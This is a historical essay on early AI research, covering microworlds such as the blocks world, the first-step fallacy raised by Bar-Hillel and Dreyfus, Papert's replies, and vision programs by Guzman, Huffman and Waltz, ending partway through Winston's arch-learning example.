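# Microworlds and the first-step fallacy in early AI research

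## What microworlds were and why researchers built them

A microworld is a small artificial domain whose objects, relations and actions a programmer specifies in advance. Artificial intelligence researchers wrote many of their best-known programs of the 1960s and 1970s for such domains. The most famous was the blocks world, a table of toy blocks that a real or simulated robot arm could move. Some blocks-world programs identified objects in camera images or planned how to build towers, and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU answered typed English questions about the blocks. Many researchers saw these programs as steps toward machines with the full range of human intelligence. Critics replied that success in such a restricted setting was not evidence of progress toward that goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistaken inference the first-step fallacy.

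Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the AI Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote most of the case for microworlds. They set out their reasons in proposals and progress reports to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the part of the US Defense Department that paid for much of the work.

### Symbolic AI and its goal

The blocks-world programs belong to symbolic AI, the approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols, facts and rules written by programmers. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) defined its basic unit, the description, as a data structure in which individual symbols stand for features of a situation and other symbols stand for the relations between them. A program's primitives are the basic concepts or features from which it builds all its descriptions.

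Minsky and Papert's opening example was a program that T. G. Evans wrote in 1964 to solve intelligence-test puzzles that ask which of several figures relates to figure C as figure B relates to figure A. The program describes A and C, then changes its description of A until it fits B. It describes that change, applies it to the description of C, and picks the answer figure that best fits the result. If no figure stands out, it starts again with different descriptions. On standard tests it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds. Minsky and Papert granted that it could handle only one kind of problem and did not improve with practice, but they still called such a theory of analogy "a necessary and important step".

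They largely dismissed the main alternative, in which a machine learns by making many small adjustments to numerical weights. They suspected, but could not prove, that no such method could train a network of several layers. Present-day neural networks learn this way, so the suspicion was wrong, but in 1971 it made explicit symbols look like the only serious candidate.

The builders used "general intelligence" to mean the versatility of an ordinary person. Minsky and Papert wrote that even a young child can do many things, while each of their programs could do only one. Somebody had to redesign a program for a slightly different task, whereas a person works out what to do, asks someone or reads a book. They wanted a machine that people could instruct informally and that would fill in the trivial details from common sense, the everyday understanding of things and people that adults use without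 stating it.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose research centred on human problem solving, gave the approach its boldest formulation. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they hypothesized that being a "physical symbol system", a machine that stores and transforms structures of symbols, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. According to the gloss reproduced in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized further to show general intelligence. On that view, a small symbolic program differs from a generally intelligent one only in size and organization, so a researcher who accepts it has good reason to start small.

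### The blocks world

Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, listed the kind of facts that his program stored about its table. A small scene needs only a few of them:

- (IS B1 BLOCK) and (COLOR-OF B1 RED): B1 is a red block.
- (IS B2 PYRAMID) and (SUPPORT B1 B2): B2 is a pyramid, and it stands on B1.
- (CLEARTOP B2): nothing stands on B2.
- (CONTAIN BOX1 B4): the box holds an object called B4.

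The permitted actions, such as GRASP, PICKUP and PUTON, are short procedures that call one another. To clear B1, for example, the program checks whether B1 supports anything and finds the pyramid B2. It then calls a procedure for getting rid of B2, and that procedure finds an empty place on the table and puts B2 there. The program checks B1 again, finds nothing on it, and records (CLEARTOP B1).

When the arm moves an object, the program has to update its stored facts. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, described a rule for this. When an object moves, the program erases any statement that the old support still supports it. The program can leave the pyramid's colour unchanged, because moving an object does not usually change its colour. Without rules like these, the program would have to work out every relation again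 after every move. Minsky and Papert said this was a common reason why systems that can handle toy problems fail on real ones.

The domain contains nothing else. No block is chipped, sticky or too heavy to lift, and the programmer knows every fact that could matter to a task.

Winograd chose such a small domain because a program can't understand English without knowledge of the world. In one of his example sentences, Sam and Bill hope to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Grammar alone doesn't settle who "they" are, but readers take the word to mean Sam and Bill because they know that the person who invites usually pays. Winograd thought it folly to try to supply everything that a person brings to a conversation, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of that. This reduced the subject matter but still required grammar, meaning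 and reasoning to work together. For much the same reason, Minsky and Papert preferred blocks and children's stories to the puzzles, games and theorem-proving of earlier AI research.

### What the simplified setting stood in for

MIT researchers used toy blocks as a simplified setting, but their target problem was how a machine could see, understand language or act sensibly in general. A target problem is the one researchers set out to solve, as opposed to the simplified one they study. A result from the simplified setting transfers when it also holds for the target problem.

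The laboratory's vision work aimed for a system approaching the versatility of human vision, according to Minsky and Papert's (1969) *1968–1969 Progress Report*, but one of its test scenes consisted of three cubes, painted dull white, against a dark background under a single lamp. Even this scene was harder to analyze than it looks. Measurements of the light along a line across the picture picked up highlights on the edges, a reflection of one cube in the top of another, the crack between two cubes, the borders of shadows and a spot of dirt. Offices and streets have highlights and shadows too, so that lesson plausibly transfers. It is much less obvious that a method for finding the straight edges of a cube helps with a coat thrown over a chair. A year later, Minsky and Papert set the goal of analyzing a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, and acknowledged that current systems did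 well only in artificially clean scenes.

### The engineer and the fairyland

Visitors often asked why the laboratory worked on special problems such as machine vision instead of on intelligence in general. Minsky and Papert answered in the 1971 progress report that a young science does best by understanding a few particular problems very thoroughly. This is how it discovers the important phenomena and difficulties, without which it risks long periods of empty speculation. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any narrow problem. Their case for microworlds in particular rests on a story about an engineer.

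An engineer analysing a physical system begins with an unrealistic model in which every part is perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and every force obeys Hooke's law, growing in proportion to the stretch. The equations then give the absurd result that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. An experienced engineer does not discard the model, because this familiar absurdity marks an interesting resonance in the real system near that frequency. The next model includes damping and coupling, and the engineer uses it only near that frequency, knowing that it is probably badly wrong elsewhere. It might yield two finite resonances close together, which explain the infinity. For finer detail, the engineer changes models again.

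Minsky and Papert gave no equations, but a textbook case shows why the absurd answer is useful. (In this case the absurdity is an infinite response, not an infinite resistance.) A force of size F, oscillating at frequency ω, pushes a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Without friction the mass swings with amplitude

F / |k − mω²|,

which is infinite when ω = √(k/m). With friction of strength c the amplitude becomes

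F / √((k − mω²)² + c²ω²),

which is finite everywhere and, for small c, peaks very near the same frequency. The frictionless model gets the height of the peak wrong and its position nearly right.

Minsky and Papert called each such model a "micro-world". They acknowledged that it was a "fairyland", so simplified that almost any statement about it would be literally false of the real world. They still planned to put a large part of their effort into building microworlds and finding out how a larger system could use them without being misled.

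The comparison with engineering makes the blocks world look somewhat better founded than it was. In the textbook case, the frictionless model is the better model with c set to zero, so the engineer knows what is missing and can use mechanics to work out the effect of putting it back. No one had a theory of ordinary understanding that included the blocks world as a simple special case, so a programmer had no comparable way to tell which results would still hold once everything left out was put back. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this. They described the use of such false but helpful models as a central problem of artificial intelligence, and they hoped to learn how to do what the engineer does.

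The story also explains why they wanted many microworlds. They thought that people reason with a stock of simple models and a knowledge of when to use each, so they saw a microworld as a possible part of the finished mind as well as a convenient place to test programs. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) also counts the network of positions in a chess problem as a microworld. They planned to build several microworlds and "knit them together". Each would be a small but complete problem-solver, written so that other programs could read its contents and use its simple-minded solutions as first drafts of better ones.

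In their October 1971 proposal, Minsky and Papert sketched a modest example of joining two microworlds. A new microworld would cover what block structures are for, such as storing things in boxes, and would use the existing blocks world for how to make them. They expected no great difficulty in joining the two, but noted that nobody had yet done it.

### "Only large"

The plan depends on a premise about knowledge that Minsky and Papert had stated a year earlier in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). They used a scene from a children's story to consider what a program would need to understand a character's words. In the scene, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't a very good one and offers him her lollipop for it.

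They tried several answers. If the program accepts Janet's statement as true, it stores a falsehood, since the ball is nice. Attaching a probability to her statement does not help. Recording that Janet *thinks* the ball is poor comes closer but is still wrong, because she wants it. The program has to recognize that Janet is bargaining and criticizes the ball so that Bill will value it less and agree to trade. To follow the story, in which the ploy fails, the program also needs a simplified model of Bill, including whether he is the sort of person who can be fooled.

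Minsky and Papert concluded that no set of very general principles would produce this reading, and that the machine must have specific knowledge of how people, especially children, behave. They began to list the concepts Janet's story requires, including time, space, giving, begging, stealing, pretending, owning, the causes of anger, and the relative value of foods and toys. The list seemed endless at first, but they wrote that it "is only large" and that new concepts become harder to find and less necessary after a while. They guessed that a powerful intelligence could manage in the real world with the equivalent of fewer than a million statements. Assembling these would take many years of labour, as an encyclopedia does, but people would not have to write them all, because past some threshold the system could continue by reading, arguing and experimenting.

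The microworld approach depends on separate areas of life sharing enough basic concepts that each microworld makes the next one easier to build. If they do, a few good microworlds would cover a meaningful part of the knowledge required. But if understanding each area keeps requiring knowledge of others, as bargaining requires knowledge of owning, wanting and deceiving, then ten finished microworlds may leave researchers about as far from solving the target problem as one did.

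Minsky and Papert had little evidence for convergence and offered it as a conjecture that depended on finding the right primitives. Some of what they wrote in 1971 makes it hard to test. They observed that the common-sense knowledge involved in getting to the airport or changing a tire could fill a small book, and that each new area fills another. They expected new areas to require less new knowledge eventually, but thought nobody could reasonably expect this before a system had the breadth of knowledge that a child acquires in elementary school. No program of the period came close, so neither a continued need for new knowledge nor a success with blocks could show whether the premise was true. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in the revised edition of *What Computers Can't Do* (1979), called the belief in convergence totally unjustified.

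### Two questions about a working program

By October 1971 Eugene Charniak, a graduate student at the laboratory, had a program that dealt with a similar story. In the story, Jack has a box of paints, Janet wants them, and she tells him that they make his picture of an airplane look funny. When asked why Janet said the paints were bad, the program answered that she wanted them. The program took its input in a special format, and Minsky and Papert translated the exchange into English for their readers.

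Anyone with a copy of this program could test whether it works in its microworld by running it and comparing its answers with those of a person who has read the story. But no number of runs on Jack and Janet will show whether its success there bears on the target problem, which is understanding stories in general. Answering that question requires stories nobody prepared the program for, or an independent reason to believe that knowledge converges.

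The field's way of working made the two questions easy to confuse. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) described AI as largely taking up one task after another, first with crude programs and later with gradual refinements. Such refinements are real, measurable progress on the task. But Charniak could have improved his program until it answered every question about the paints correctly and still have had to start a new catalogue for a story about a visit to the dentist.

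## The dispute over first steps, 1960–1968

Bar-Hillel saw researchers confuse these two questions in machine translation a decade before Charniak's program. When the field held its first conference, at MIT in June 1952, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. By the end of 1958, it occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and cost about three million dollars a year. These estimates come from his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), for which he visited almost all the major American groups.

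### The easy problems come first

Early translation programs turned Russian, German or French into rough English that an expert reader could often understand. Many researchers came to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion because the problems researchers had solved so quickly, though numerous, were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the share of problems solved is a poor guide to how much of the work is done.

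Bar-Hillel gave a numerical example in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In a Russian sentence of twenty words, twelve or thirteen have more than one possible English rendering, which gives tens of thousands of possible combinations. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three renderings, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. Judged by the number of combinations eliminated, the program appears to have done more than 99% of the job, but about a third of the ambiguous words are still unsettled, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a name he took from an earlier paper on translation. The last 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and he thought a few percent would stay out of reach.

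His example of a hard case was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a small boy who has been looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. The neighbouring words do not supply that knowledge. A rule that interprets "pen" as a writing pen whenever the word "inkstand" is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

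When Bar-Hillel showed the example to colleagues, they suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he thought absurd because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs, for example, also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine. This is a weak argument for impossibility. A machine can store the number eight and work out the rest, as Bar-Hillel more or less conceded. His better point was that nobody had seriously proposed how to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would. That was a gap in what people knew in 1960. Minsky and Papert later guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough, betting that researchers could close the gap.

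Bar-Hillel made two claims of very different strength. The weaker was that partial success had led people to underestimate what remained. This claim had support inside the field, where Oettinger (1963), who had produced the first mechanical dictionary for translation, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. The stronger claim was that no existing "or imaginable" program could work out what "pen" meant in his example sentence. That claim was false, since present-day language models interpret the sentence correctly.

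The words "first step" go back at least to a 1958 conference in Teddington, England, where John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* proposed programs that would carry out simple everyday reasoning. Bar-Hillel attacked the paper from the audience, in an exchange recounted in a forum post, *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing*. He doubted that McCarthy had taken even the first step from his plan to a working program. He also thought that no program could take an arbitrary problem and sort all the facts in the universe into those that matter to it and those that don't.

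The name "first-step fallacy" is best known through Dreyfus, who later credited it to Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel's remark, as usually reported second-hand, is that the distance from being unable to do something to doing it badly is much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well. His 1960 papers already contain the reasoning behind it.

### Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon made the best-known forecasts of the period in a talk in 1957. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted them at length. Simon told his audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and predicted that within ten years:

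- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon had some real results to support his forecasts. He, Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In 1958 the three repeated the forecasts about theorems and music. They added that, judging by their experience with logic and chess, "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to supply the extra problem-solving power. Their chess program still had bugs at the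 time, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Others extrapolated in the same way. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus pointed out that 1963 had passed without this happening.

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to American Heritage, most people took this to show only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. Simon had expected programs to win with rules of thumb like those of human masters, so he was also at least partly wrong about the method.

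### The man in the tree

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT and wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition, his fourth area, had been hard from the beginning. The chess programs of 1965 used a full-sized board, unlike those of 1956, but played about as badly.

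Dreyfus mainly criticized how the field measured progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made real progress toward reaching the moon. In a footnote, he gave the example of a program close to a microworld, which answered questions about baseball in a drastically restricted vocabulary and grammar. *Computers and Thought* presents this program as an "important initial step" toward explaining how people understand.

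Writers have used several images for the first-step fallacy. Bar-Hillel wrote of a gap. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper has a man in a tree and the alchemist of its title, who gets quicksilver from what looks like dirt and keeps trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. His brother Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, later added a monkey in a tree, and the hill that does not lead to the sky comes from Hubert's 2012 paper.

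The inference that both critics attacked runs as follows:

1. A program performs a simple form of some intelligent activity.
2. The harder forms differ from the simple one only in degree.
3. So more work of the same kind will produce the harder forms.

The success described in the first premise does not establish the second, on which the argument depends. Feigenbaum and Feldman came close to stating it outright. They placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence and saw no reason why research should not move along it to the human level, since nobody had proved that an insurmountable hurdle lay in the way. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could also say that nobody had proved the philosopher's stone impossible. The parody works because the lack of proof that a goal is impossible is very weak evidence that current work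 leads to it.

At this point the critics were making a weak claim, that early success did not justify the forecast. This left open whether the method would succeed. Dreyfus went on to make a stronger claim, that the method had a limit and was close to reaching it.

Dreyfus began his case with chess. He quoted a player who notices that an enemy rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then starts to work through moves one by one, which he called "counting out". Programs could count out, so they did well at games, or parts of games, where that was enough. They did badly where a player must first sense which part of the board is worth looking at. If this was right, the early successes came from a biased sample of problems.

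Outside games, he argued, the trouble was worse. A bettor at the races usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past form. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and the list of facts that might matter has no end. A machine that examined them all would never finish, while one that left some out would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not handle everyday situations of this sort. (He later developed the point into an argument about what makes a domain a world.)

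None of this shows how far away the ceiling is, so Dreyfus relied on the recent slowdown to judge the distance. His wording became more certain over the course of the paper. Midway through, he granted that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would push the frontier, and wrote that the boundary "may be near", but twenty pages later he wrote that it "is near".

In the stories of the tree and the alchemist, people eventually reach the goal by another route. Dreyfus himself pointed out that physicists have made gold from lead. The stories therefore support only a warning against persisting with one approach. Dreyfus took that approach to be the use of digital computers in general, which is far broader than the programs he had examined.

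### When a first step is evidence

How much a first success should count for depends on how likely it was anyway. Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, before a test, that a method extends to the target problem. Let *a* be the chance that the method passes the test if it does extend, and *b* the chance that it passes if it does not. After a pass, the probability that it extends is

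*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose *p* is 20%, and the test is a simple case that programmers picked because they could handle it. The method has a 95% chance of passing if it extends and an 80% chance if it does not. A pass raises the probability to 0.19/0.83, or about 23%. The rise is small because most methods that don't extend would also have passed, however impressive the program is to watch. If a method that doesn't extend had only a 20% chance of passing, the same success would raise the probability to 0.19/0.35, or about 54%.

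Several easy successes are stronger evidence than one. Ten independent passes of the first kind would raise the probability from 20% to about 58%. But a few researchers wrote these programs for problems they had chosen as manageable, so the successes are far from independent and the true gain would be smaller.

The weak claim therefore needs a condition. An early success does not justify the forecast unless a dead-end method would probably have failed the same test. Bar-Hillel offered translation researchers such a test. For any program they proposed, he promised to find printed Russian sentences that it would turn into gibberish or, worse, into sensible but wrong English. Correctly translating the sentences he chose would have been much stronger evidence than translating samples chosen by the program's builders.

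### Papert's reply

The fullest answer to Dreyfus was Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, a long and angry memo from January 1968. It separates three theses: that there is some limit to what computers can do in principle, that the field is stagnating, and that the limit lies just beyond what programs have already achieved. The first and third together make up the strong claim, the second is evidence for it, and none of the three is the weak claim.

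Papert thought Dreyfus had misunderstood the purpose of experiments. He wrote that the early chess programs naturally ran into difficulties, because they were meant to find the obstacles. He argued that as a science matures, its problems become more specialized and its progress harder for outsiders to see. At the start of the century, people in aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s, a metallurgist or a mathematician could make a fundamental contribution without being able to do either, and nobody judged workers in aerodynamics by their own ability to fly.

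Papert had a good example from his own laboratory, where a computer with an electronic eye and a mechanical arm picked up toy blocks. Dreyfus had complained that it took minutes to lift one. Most of the delay came from the eye. The experimenters had chosen it because a program could point it at any spot in the scene, which made programs easy to write and change. They cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's complaint was in press, but Papert attached no importance to either the delay or the improvement, since the aim was to study methods for machine vision.

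The view that experiments are meant to uncover obstacles is a strong answer to the charge of stagnation, which was the main evidence that AI research was near its limits. But it does not help forecasters, because the successes of such experiments are weak grounds for predicting a computer chess champion within ten years.

Papert also objected to the scale of the evidence. Every project that Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming effort than developing a new programming language. Someone who believes the task is infinitely difficult, Papert wrote, ought to dismiss such efforts as surface-scratching instead of drawing profound conclusions from their failure. The same arithmetic supports him. Suppose a one-person project has a 10% chance of producing a good chess program within a few years if its method extends, and a 5% chance if it does not. If the probability that the method extends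 was 20% beforehand, the project's failure lowers it only to about 19%. The failure of small projects therefore can't establish a general limit, which again counts against the strong claim. Their success can't establish that there is no limit either, which supports the weak claim.

The most famous point in the dispute concerned chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. When a newsletter reprinted the game under his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, the boundary was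 not where Dreyfus had put it. If only a world champion would count, the boundary lay beyond nearly every human player and could hardly be called near. The game seriously damaged the strong claim but not the weak one, since the world title was still thirty years off and the program could only play chess.

Papert replied to the racetrack argument that human bettors also overlook the decisive fact, and that Dreyfus was comparing the machine with an imaginary person who never does. Dreyfus had also argued that a computer could not work out a word's meaning from its context, because the context consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. Papert answered with a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can find that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. These replies show that Dreyfus had not proved a limit in principle, though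 they do not supply the missing programs.

Papert also defended Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of hiding the poor results in chess. In 1962 Simon had published a study of rules for finding winning combinations. Dreyfus thought it hinted that the championship was close, but Papert found no such hint. Four months after the study, Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing chess programs mediocre. Papert allowed that the study might partly confirm the ideas behind Simon's optimism, but said that confirming the theory was "a very far cry from making a champion chess machine". Papert, the field's most forceful defender, was making the weak claim almost word for word. He did not defend the ten-year deadline, which had run out two months before.

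Slow progress alone could not settle the dispute. In his preface to the 1972 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Oettinger noted that Dreyfus took it as a sign of impenetrable barriers rather than a normal part of overcoming enormous difficulties. Papert had distinguished Turing Barriers, which are things no finite machine can do, from Theory Barriers, which are limits of current knowledge, and from shortages of money and of capable people. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, conclude that Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers, and the later record in chess, translation and face recognition supports them. They also think he was right that early researchers too readily expected their successes in clean, well-defined domains to carry over into everyday life.

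Papert expected shortages of money and people to matter most. He held that intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on that knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large. Even a robot that could only see and use simple tools might need to know about light, shadow, perspective and what makes a pile of objects stable. He thought such a robot was perhaps more than one programmer could build on one IBM 7094, a large computer of the time. His laboratory was already putting a team to work on the problem with toy blocks.

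## What the blocks-world programs could do, 1963–1975

Lawrence Roberts, a graduate student at MIT, tried machine vision on simple solids before Papert's team did. In 1963 he finished a program that found the lines in a photograph of flat-sided objects and built a three-dimensional model of the scene. Roberts supplied three shapes: a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism. The program stretched, turned and joined copies of these until their outlines matched the lines in the photograph. It calculated how far away an object was from the assumption that the object rested on the ground or on another object. It could then draw the scene from another side.

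Such a program can find only objects it can build from its list of shapes. Over the next nine years, other researchers looked for a method that would handle flat-sided blocks of any shape, and largely succeeded.

### Finding the objects in a line drawing

Adolfo Guzman, a student of Minsky's, took up the problem in the mid-1960s. Decades later, in his MIT class *Lecture 7*, Patrick Winston said that Guzman had bought a large set of toy blocks on a government contract and taken many pictures of them. Guzman's program started from a line drawing of blocks and worked out which regions belonged to the same object.

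Guzman's program relied on two kinds of junction, the points where lines meet. In an arrow, three lines meet, with the shaft between two barbs. In a fork, three lines spread out like a Y. Guzman noticed that the regions on either side of an arrow's shaft usually belong to one object, as do the three regions around a fork. The program recorded a link between each such pair of regions as evidence that they belonged to the same object.

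Guzman then had to decide how many links two regions must share before the program joined them. Requiring only one link merged the two objects in Winston's example into one, while requiring two left one face unattached. Under the rule that worked, the program joined regions that shared two links, then counted the links between the resulting groups and joined those groups in the same way.

On some drawings the program still reached conclusions that people found silly, so researchers asked why it worked when it did. It worked because three faces meet at most corners of a block, and such corners usually appear in a drawing as arrows or forks. An arrow is therefore good evidence of a three-faced corner, though not proof. Winston repeated a story about Guzman's thesis defence, without vouching for it, in which Minsky wanted to make Guzman a professor and another examiner, David Huffman, wanted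 to reject the thesis as ad hoc.

### Eighteen ways to label a junction

Huffman, a mathematician, replaced Guzman's evidence with geometry. To do so, he assumed a world even simpler than a pile of toy blocks, in which exactly three faces meet at every corner, there are no shadows or cracks, and the viewer never stands at one of the rare spots from which separate edges happen to line up. Max Clowes in Britain had the same idea independently, according to teaching notes for the programming system Poplog.

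In this world, a line in the drawing can stand for three kinds of edge:

- At a convex edge, both faces are visible and they bulge toward the viewer, as at the near edge of a box.
- At a concave edge, both faces are visible and they fold inward, as where a box meets the table.
- At a boundary, only one of the two faces is visible, and it hides whatever lies behind it.

A boundary needs two labels, one for each side on which the nearer surface can lie, so there are four labels in all. If labels could combine freely, a junction of two lines would have 4² = 16 possible labellings and a junction of three lines would have 4³ = 64. Geometry allows far fewer:

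| Junction | Lines | Conceivable labellings | Labellings that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (a simple corner) | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Fork | 3 | 64 | 5 |
| Arrow | 3 | 64 | 3 |
| T | 3 | 64 | 4 |
| Total | | 208 | 18 |

One can derive the list by imagining three planes that cross at a point and divide the space around it into eight parts. An object can fill one, three, five or seven of them. Huffman's rules exclude two, four and six because more than three faces would then meet. A viewer can look at the point from any of the empty parts. If the object fills seven parts, the viewer has only one place to look from and sees a fork with three concave lines, like the inside corner of a room. If it fills one part, there are seven places to look from, but they give only three kinds of view: a fork with three convex lines, an arrow with a convex shaft and boundaries for barbs, and an L made of two boundaries.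 A T appears where one object partly hides another. Its crossbar is always a boundary, and its stem can have any of the four labels.

These are the possibilities for the other three junctions:

- **Arrow:** boundary barbs with a convex shaft, convex barbs with a concave shaft, or concave barbs with a convex shaft.
- **L:** two boundaries (two ways), or one boundary with one convex or concave line (four ways).
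- **Fork:** all convex, all concave, or one concave line with two boundaries (three ways).

### A drawing worked by elimination

Winston worked through a fragment of a drawing with four junctions. The fragment could show a box standing on a wide platform, flush with the platform's front, seen from above and to the left. The corners of the box's left side are P (bottom front), Q (bottom back), R (top back) and S (top front). Four lines join them in a ring, and one more line runs from each of P, R and S to the edge of the picture. P and R are arrows, Q is an L and S is a fork. If each junction is labelled independently, there are 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 270 possible combinations.

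1. Line PQ is the shaft of the arrow at P. A shaft is convex or concave, never a boundary.
2. That rules out four of the six possibilities at Q. Both of the remaining two make QR a boundary. If PQ is convex, the nearer surface lies outside the box's left side, and if PQ is concave, the left side is nearer.
3. Line QR is a barb of the arrow at R, and only one kind of arrow has boundary barbs. In that arrow the shaft RS is convex and the left side is the nearer surface, so PQ must be concave.
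4. Only one kind of arrow has a concave shaft, and its barbs are convex. The two other lines at P, including SP, are therefore convex.
5. The fork at S now has two convex lines. The only fork with any convex line has three, so the last line is convex too.

Only one of the 270 combinations survives, and it is the one a person sees. The method never uses a description of a box.

The same catalogue can expose impossible drawings. In another of Winston's examples, the reasoning requires both lines of an L junction to be convex. The catalogue has no such L, so no object in Huffman's world could produce the drawing. A drawing can pass this test and still show something that no one could build. Some drawings of buildable objects also fail, because four faces meet at one of the object's corners.

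### Waltz adds shadows

The program in Waltz's *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972) accepted much of what Huffman had left out: shadows, cracks, some corners where more than three faces meet, and edges that line up by accident. Each line's label now also recorded whether the surface on each side was directly lit, in another object's shadow, or turned away from the light. The number of labels rose from four to more than fifty, and the number of junction labellings rose from eighteen to thousands. A fork alone had almost three thousand, even before Waltz took the tilt of its surfaces into account.

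The obvious way to use such a catalogue is to try a labelling at one junction, then one that fits at the next, and go back whenever nothing fits. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the drawing. Winston, who shared an office with Waltz, remembered him starting such a search and watching the lights on the computer to see whether it had crashed. In Waltz's slightly different account, he expected to need a full search but first wrote a filter to shorten the lists of possibilities. Like the steps above at P, Q, R and S, the filter compared each junction only with its neighbours and deleted a labelling as soon as any one neighbour had nothing to match it.

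Waltz wrote that he was amazed when the filter alone left a single label for every line in the first few scenes he tried. In more complicated scenes, a few lines usually kept more than one label, and some of those were ambiguous to him as well. The running time grew in proportion to the number of lines.

The much larger catalogue made the problem easier because more detailed labels are less likely to agree by chance. Waltz gave the example of the outline that separates the objects from the table behind them. In an early scheme with seven labels, three could appear on this outline, so two labels picked at random would both qualify about 18% of the time. With the full set, only seven labels could appear there, and the figure fell below 2%. Waltz concluded that the program had needed a better description of scenes more than it needed cleverer rules.

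He supplied that description by hand, which took him about a year and a half, according to Winston. Waltz compared the catalogue to a dictionary whose range "defines the universe of the program". The program also assumed flat faces and a level table that had no holes and filled the whole view. It needed a reasonably good line drawing, though it could handle some missing lines. Other programs had to find the lines in a camera image, which was hard even with three white cubes.

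Winston said that Huffman's method "worked on the wrong problem", and he credited Waltz with applying a sound method to the right one. This sequence is probably the best support from the blocks world for Minsky and Papert's engineer. Huffman's world was a fairyland, but the method of matching labels between neighbours still worked when Waltz made the world more realistic.

The more realistic world still consisted of flat-sided solids. The method requires each line to keep the same label along its whole length, but a line on a curved surface can change from convex to boundary partway along. Waltz expected no particular problem with cylinders, spheres and cones. He thought a similar program might handle furniture and tools by using simplified "envelopes", once someone had worked out how to reconstruct the hidden parts of a scene. Researchers later argued over whether the method had generalized.

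### Learning what an arch is

Labels divide a scene into objects but do not name their arrangements. Minsky and Papert illustrated this with an arch of three blocks. In one sense the arch is only the blocks, but it has properties that depend on their arrangement and that no single block has. Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis described a program that learned such arrangements from examples.

A teacher showed the program a series of scenes and told it whether each one was an arch. The program turned every scene into a network, in which points stood for objects and connections stood for relations between them. It then compared the new network with its current model of an arch. A typical series went like this:

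1. The first scene is an arch, with two upright bricks and a third lying across them. The description of this scene becomes the first model.
2. In the second scene the third brick lies on the ground beside the uprights, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The important difference is that the uprights no longer support the brick. The program changes "is supported by" in the model to "must be supported by".
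3. In the third scene the uprights touch each other, and the teacher again says that this is not an arch. The program adds a rule that the uprights must not touch.
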